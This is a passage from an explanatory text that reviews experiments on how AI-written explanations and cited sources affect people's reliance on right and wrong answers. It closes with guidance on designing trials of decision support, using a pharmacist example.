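Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested written explanations from a language model. They asked 80 crowd workers to each judge 20 claims that other people had written to be as misleading as possible. For each claim, GPT-3.5 read ten passages from Wikipedia and wrote a verdict with a short explanation. Its verdict was right for 78 per cent of the claims.

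Each worker saw one of five kinds of help. The table shows how often they judged claims correctly:

| What people saw with the claim | When the model's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against from the model | 73% | 56% |
| Ten passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |

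When the model was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. This doesn't show in the averages over all claims, which favour the explanation. People who read it were 74 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for people who read the passages, and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

When the model was wrong, people who saw both the explanation and the passages still judged only 43 per cent of the claims correctly, even though they spent 2.7 minutes per claim and so probably read the passages. People who saw the explanation alone judged 35 per cent correctly. With 16 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

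People who did catch a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One correct claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled it false, but its explanation included the facts that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and lies in a cemetery in the Bronx. The models of 2026 are far better than GPT-3.5 and would probably make fewer mistakes on such claims. They might also contradict themselves less, which would deprive readers of their most useful clue that an explanation is wrong.

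The model's verdict was right 80 per cent of the time when the ten passages from the search included all the evidence needed, and 68 per cent of the time when some was missing.

### Sources, contradictions and follow-up questions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of explanations from the effect of sources. Each of the 308 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no or two-option questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers wrote Theta's answers in advance and made half of them wrong. An answer could come with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

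| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gaps are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires.

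Explanations also made people less likely to follow up on wrong answers. Without an explanation or sources, participants would probably have asked a follow-up question after 65 per cent of the wrong answers. With an explanation, this fell to 28 per cent, and their average confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7.

The best display depends on the system's accuracy. Theta was right half the time in this experiment, and people made correct decisions in 52.6 per cent of cases with sources alone and 51.5 per cent with sources and an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 80 per cent of the time, the figures would be 65.1 and 68.5 per cent. Accepting every answer would then do better than either display, at 80 per cent, because people who overruled the system on these questions were usually mistaken. Real users might well behave differently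 with a more accurate system, so this calculation shows only how much the result depends on Theta's artificially low accuracy.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, so most benefited little from the links directly. People who opened a source after a wrong answer reached the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but did not open them. Those who opened sources chose to do so and may have been more careful anyway. The sources in the experiment were also real and mostly accurate, whereas citations from working systems often fail to support the sentences they accompany.

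Contradictions helped participants spot wrong answers here as well. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83 per cent of the other explained wrong answers. The lower figure comes from only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons.

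In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them thought that, at least in some cases, its responses described fairly faithfully how it had reached its answer. Some thought so because the response cited sources, others because it proceeded step by step. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly rejected the idea. Many users may therefore read a justification as a report of how the system reached its answer, even if the developer never presents it as one.

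### Judging the same two answers twice

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested explanations that state an answer's weaknesses. Crowd workers saw two answers to the same question, one of which the researchers had deliberately made worse, and said which they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with one of three kinds of explanation and judged it again.

A source explanation listed the passages behind the better answer and described the worse one as having "no traceable origin". A grounding explanation linked each statement in the better answer to a passage and included a warning that nobody could reliably check the claims in the worse one. A coverage explanation listed topics missing from the worse answer. Each kind of explanation had ten questions.

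Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing the explanations and in 165 afterwards. In 69 comparisons they switched from the worse answer to the better one (27 with grounding, 23 with source attribution and 19 with coverage). Switches were most common with grounding, though the differences are small and the paper's introduction calls source attribution the strongest influence.

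The increase is large, but the study is weaker evidence than one would expect from 300 comparisons, because only 21 people took part and six of them supplied 60 per cent of the judgments. No group judged the pair twice without explanations, so some people may have changed their minds because the task seemed to invite it. Łajewska and Balog also measured trust and did not ask anyone to use the answers to make a decision.

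All the explanations were truthful, and the warnings came close to telling people which answer was worse. A deployed system would first have to detect the weakness itself. If it wrongly attached the warning to the better answer, people might follow it just as readily, but the experiment did not test this. Even with correct warnings, workers did not prefer the better answer in 45 per cent of comparisons. In their comments, some explained that they liked answers that were clearer or more practical, and several dismissed sources as irrelevant to matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film.

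### An answer that is cheap to check

Fok and Weld explain these mixed results by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI reports that a maze has a route to the exit, and the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the user can check whether it crosses a wall.

The time saved can be large. Suppose the pharmacist needs 20 minutes to answer a question herself and 2 minutes to check the tool's answer, and the tool is right 80 per cent of the time. If she checks every answer and starts again only when the check fails, she spends

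2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 minutes per question on average,

and, provided her checks are reliable, she accepts no wrong answers. Checking saves time as long as it takes less than 16 minutes. An explanation that leaves checking as slow as starting again gives her no reason to check, and she will probably accept the answer or ignore the tool.

On this argument, an explanation can help with a single decision without being faithful. A list of the ranker's exact weights would be faithful, but the pharmacist could not tell from it whether the dose is right.

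Fok and Weld classify 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation helped people verify the AI's answer. They judge that it did in five tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24 tasks, where they judge that the explanation did not help, people working with the AI did better than either alone in only three, and in those three they also did so without explanations.

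The table supports the argument less firmly than its neat division suggests. Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves, after the results were available. One of the five successes is a quiz experiment that Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed as showing no joint advantage, because the AI outperformed even the top players. In another, González and colleagues had people accept or reject the system's answers but did not measure how well people answered the questions alone.

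*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefits. Participants chose between four maze exits with help from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers varied the size of the maze and the form of the explanation, which was either a highlighted path or a list of directions such as "left, up, right". They report that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations made checking easier. This finding is the main reply to the criticism that explanations cause overreliance, because many of the explanations in earlier experiments did not make checking easier.

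Every wrong answer in these mazes came with a path that crossed a wall, so users always had a flaw to find. A language model that gives the wrong dose may supply a fluent explanation with no such flaw, as GPT-3.5 often did. A quick check can catch wrong answers only if their explanations look different from those for right answers.

### Checking a ranked list

The verification argument applies less well to a ranking. When passage B comes first, the pharmacist can check that it is a national guideline and that it states the dose. Its position also implies that no other passage is more useful to her, which she can't confirm by reading B alone.

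Fok and Weld discuss a maze that raises the same difficulty. It has three exits, and the user wants the one with the shortest route. They predict that drawing a route to the recommended exit would hardly help, because the user still wouldn't know the distance to the others. They expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. They did not test either prediction. The user would also have to trust that each line is the shortest route to its exit, since a shorter one might exist.

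For the pharmacist's three passages, the equivalent is showing the best evidence from A and C beside the evidence from B. She can read all three in a few minutes. Comparing 100 candidates at 2 minutes each would take more than three hours, and would still leave out any document that the first search missed.

How much this matters depends on the task. A pharmacist looking up a dose needs only one reliable source, so she can stop at the first passage that meets her standards, even if a better one is ranked lower. A patent examiner looking for the closest earlier invention needs to know that nothing closer exists, which an explanation of the top result cannot show.

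Checking an answer by searching elsewhere can also go wrong. Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people searched the web to evaluate misleading news articles. Of 765 queries, 354 came from searches that ended with the person believing the article. These queries shared more words with the article's headline than the others did, and on average they returned results from less reliable sites. The data don't show what people clicked on, and people who already believed an article may have been more inclined to copy its words. Still, a pharmacist who checks an answer by pasting its wording into a search engine may just find more pages that repeat it.

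### Arguments against the top answer

Another way to limit overreliance is to show people the case against the first answer, as Watson's evidence profile did when it showed that popularity favoured Bolivia. In Si and colleagues' experiment, showing people arguments on both sides raised their accuracy from 35 to 56 per cent when the model's verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 per cent when the verdict was right, because the model could generate convincing arguments for a false claim.

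Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If *p* is the share of right verdicts, the two-sided display loses 14 points on that share and gains 21 points on the rest, so it comes out ahead only if

21(1 − *p*) > 14*p*, that is, if *p* is below 0.6.

GPT-3.5 was right on 78 per cent of the claims, so one-sided explanations gave better results overall than two-sided ones. The two-sided display could be the better choice where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer. In this experiment, though, people who read the passages without arguments did nearly as well as those shown both sides when GPT-3.5 was wrong, and better when it was right.

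A system could also give counterarguments only when it is unsure. Bansal and colleagues tried explaining the AI's top two choices only when its confidence was below the median. This rule suited the reviews, because the less confident half contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less often in that half, but their final decisions did not improve significantly. The AI was right on 18 of those 25 reviews, so someone who merely became more suspicious would reject many correct suggestions.

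Designers can instead ask users to commit to a judgment before they see the system's answer. Fok and Weld report that explanations shown too early can anchor people to the AI's view. A pharmacist who has already written down "5 mg" will notice if the tool gives 10 mg, and will have a reason to check the source. According to Fok and Weld, such measures can increase accuracy, but they take more time and effort and can make users less satisfied. They may also help little when the pharmacist has no idea of the answer, which is often why she searched.

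The workers in the study by Łajewska and Balog committed to a first judgment of the answers, and many revised it when they read the explanations. We can't tell from this study whether committing first helped, because every worker judged the answers before seeing the explanations.

### From crowd workers to clinicians and lawyers

These experiments used crowd workers or other members of the public, and none had clinicians, lawyers or patent examiners work through a ranked list. Their results apply only partly to such experts.

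Knowledge of the subject should make some errors much easier to find. Fok and Weld point out that a person can verify an answer only with enough knowledge to recognise a correct one. A radiologist who sees that an AI based a lung cancer diagnosis on a mark outside the lung has good reason to distrust it. A pharmacist would notice a dose ten times too high, whatever explanation came with it. Many of the people misled by GPT-3.5 said they trusted the explanation because they knew nothing about the subject.

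Experts also use search tools for topics outside their speciality, where they may resemble the crowd workers. Confidence in their own knowledge can also lead people to ignore a good explanation, as Łajewska and Balog saw in some of their participants' comments. Bansal and colleagues found that the AI helped most where it succeeded on items that people found hard. This suggests that a tool that makes the same mistakes as its expert users will not help them catch those mistakes, however good its explanations are.

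Incentives differ as well. A crowd worker who accepts a wrong answer loses a few cents, while a clinician may harm a patient. Vasconcelos and colleagues predict that people check more when more is at stake, but time pressure in a clinic makes each check harder. Observation also changes behaviour. Kim and colleagues found that the rate of opening sources was 64 per cent when people thought aloud and 26 per cent in the online experiment. The two studies differed in other ways, but a hospital trial in which a researcher sits beside the doctor could easily overestimate how much doctors check alone.

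The experiments with laypeople are therefore good evidence that fluent explanations can lead people to accept errors they cannot check, but they do not reliably show how many errors people in a particular profession would accept.

### What a trial of decision support should report

A hospital that wants to know whether explanations help its pharmacists can run its own trial with simulated cases. These invented results come from two groups that each decide 100 cases, 60 with right advice and 40 with wrong advice:

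| | Ranked list only | Ranked list with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions after right advice | 48 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Correct decisions after wrong advice | 16 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Median time per case | 3.0 minutes | 2.2 minutes |

The separate rows show that pharmacists with explanations reached the right answer less often when the advice was wrong, even though they rejected slightly more of that advice. They may, for example, have moved from a wrong first passage to a wrong second one. Someone who read only the total and the time would miss this and buy the explanations, because the total number of correct decisions rose from 64 to 66 and the pharmacists worked faster.

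A trial should count both how often users reject a wrong answer and how often they then find the right one. Fok and Weld give the example of two people who can always tell whether an AI is right. The AI is right 10 per cent of the time. Alone, one person is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Both rely on the AI only when it is right, but with its help the first reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent and the second only 55 per cent. The trial therefore also needs a group that works without the tool, to show whether the tool improves decisions.

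For ranked lists, the wrong advice in an experiment should include lists that put the best candidate second or third, lists that omit it, and explanations that cite a passage that doesn't support the answer. Pharmacists might catch the first kind of error by reading further down the list and the third by opening the source, yet miss the second every time, and a single detection rate would hide this difference.

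Ratings of helpfulness can't replace these counts. In the experiment by González and colleagues, at least 80 per cent of participants in each group that received a confidence score or an explanation found the responses helpful, although the groups' accuracy ranged from 68 to 78 per cent. Half the people who received only the answer also found it helpful, and they decided little better than chance.

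The trial also needs enough wrong answers. If pharmacists reject 20 of 40 wrong answers, the 95 per cent interval for their detection rate runs from about 35 to 65 per cent, and it is wider if each pharmacist decides many of the cases. The difference between 20 and 22 rejections in the table could therefore easily be chance. Researchers add wrong answers deliberately because a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time would make only about 40 errors in 800 ordinary cases.
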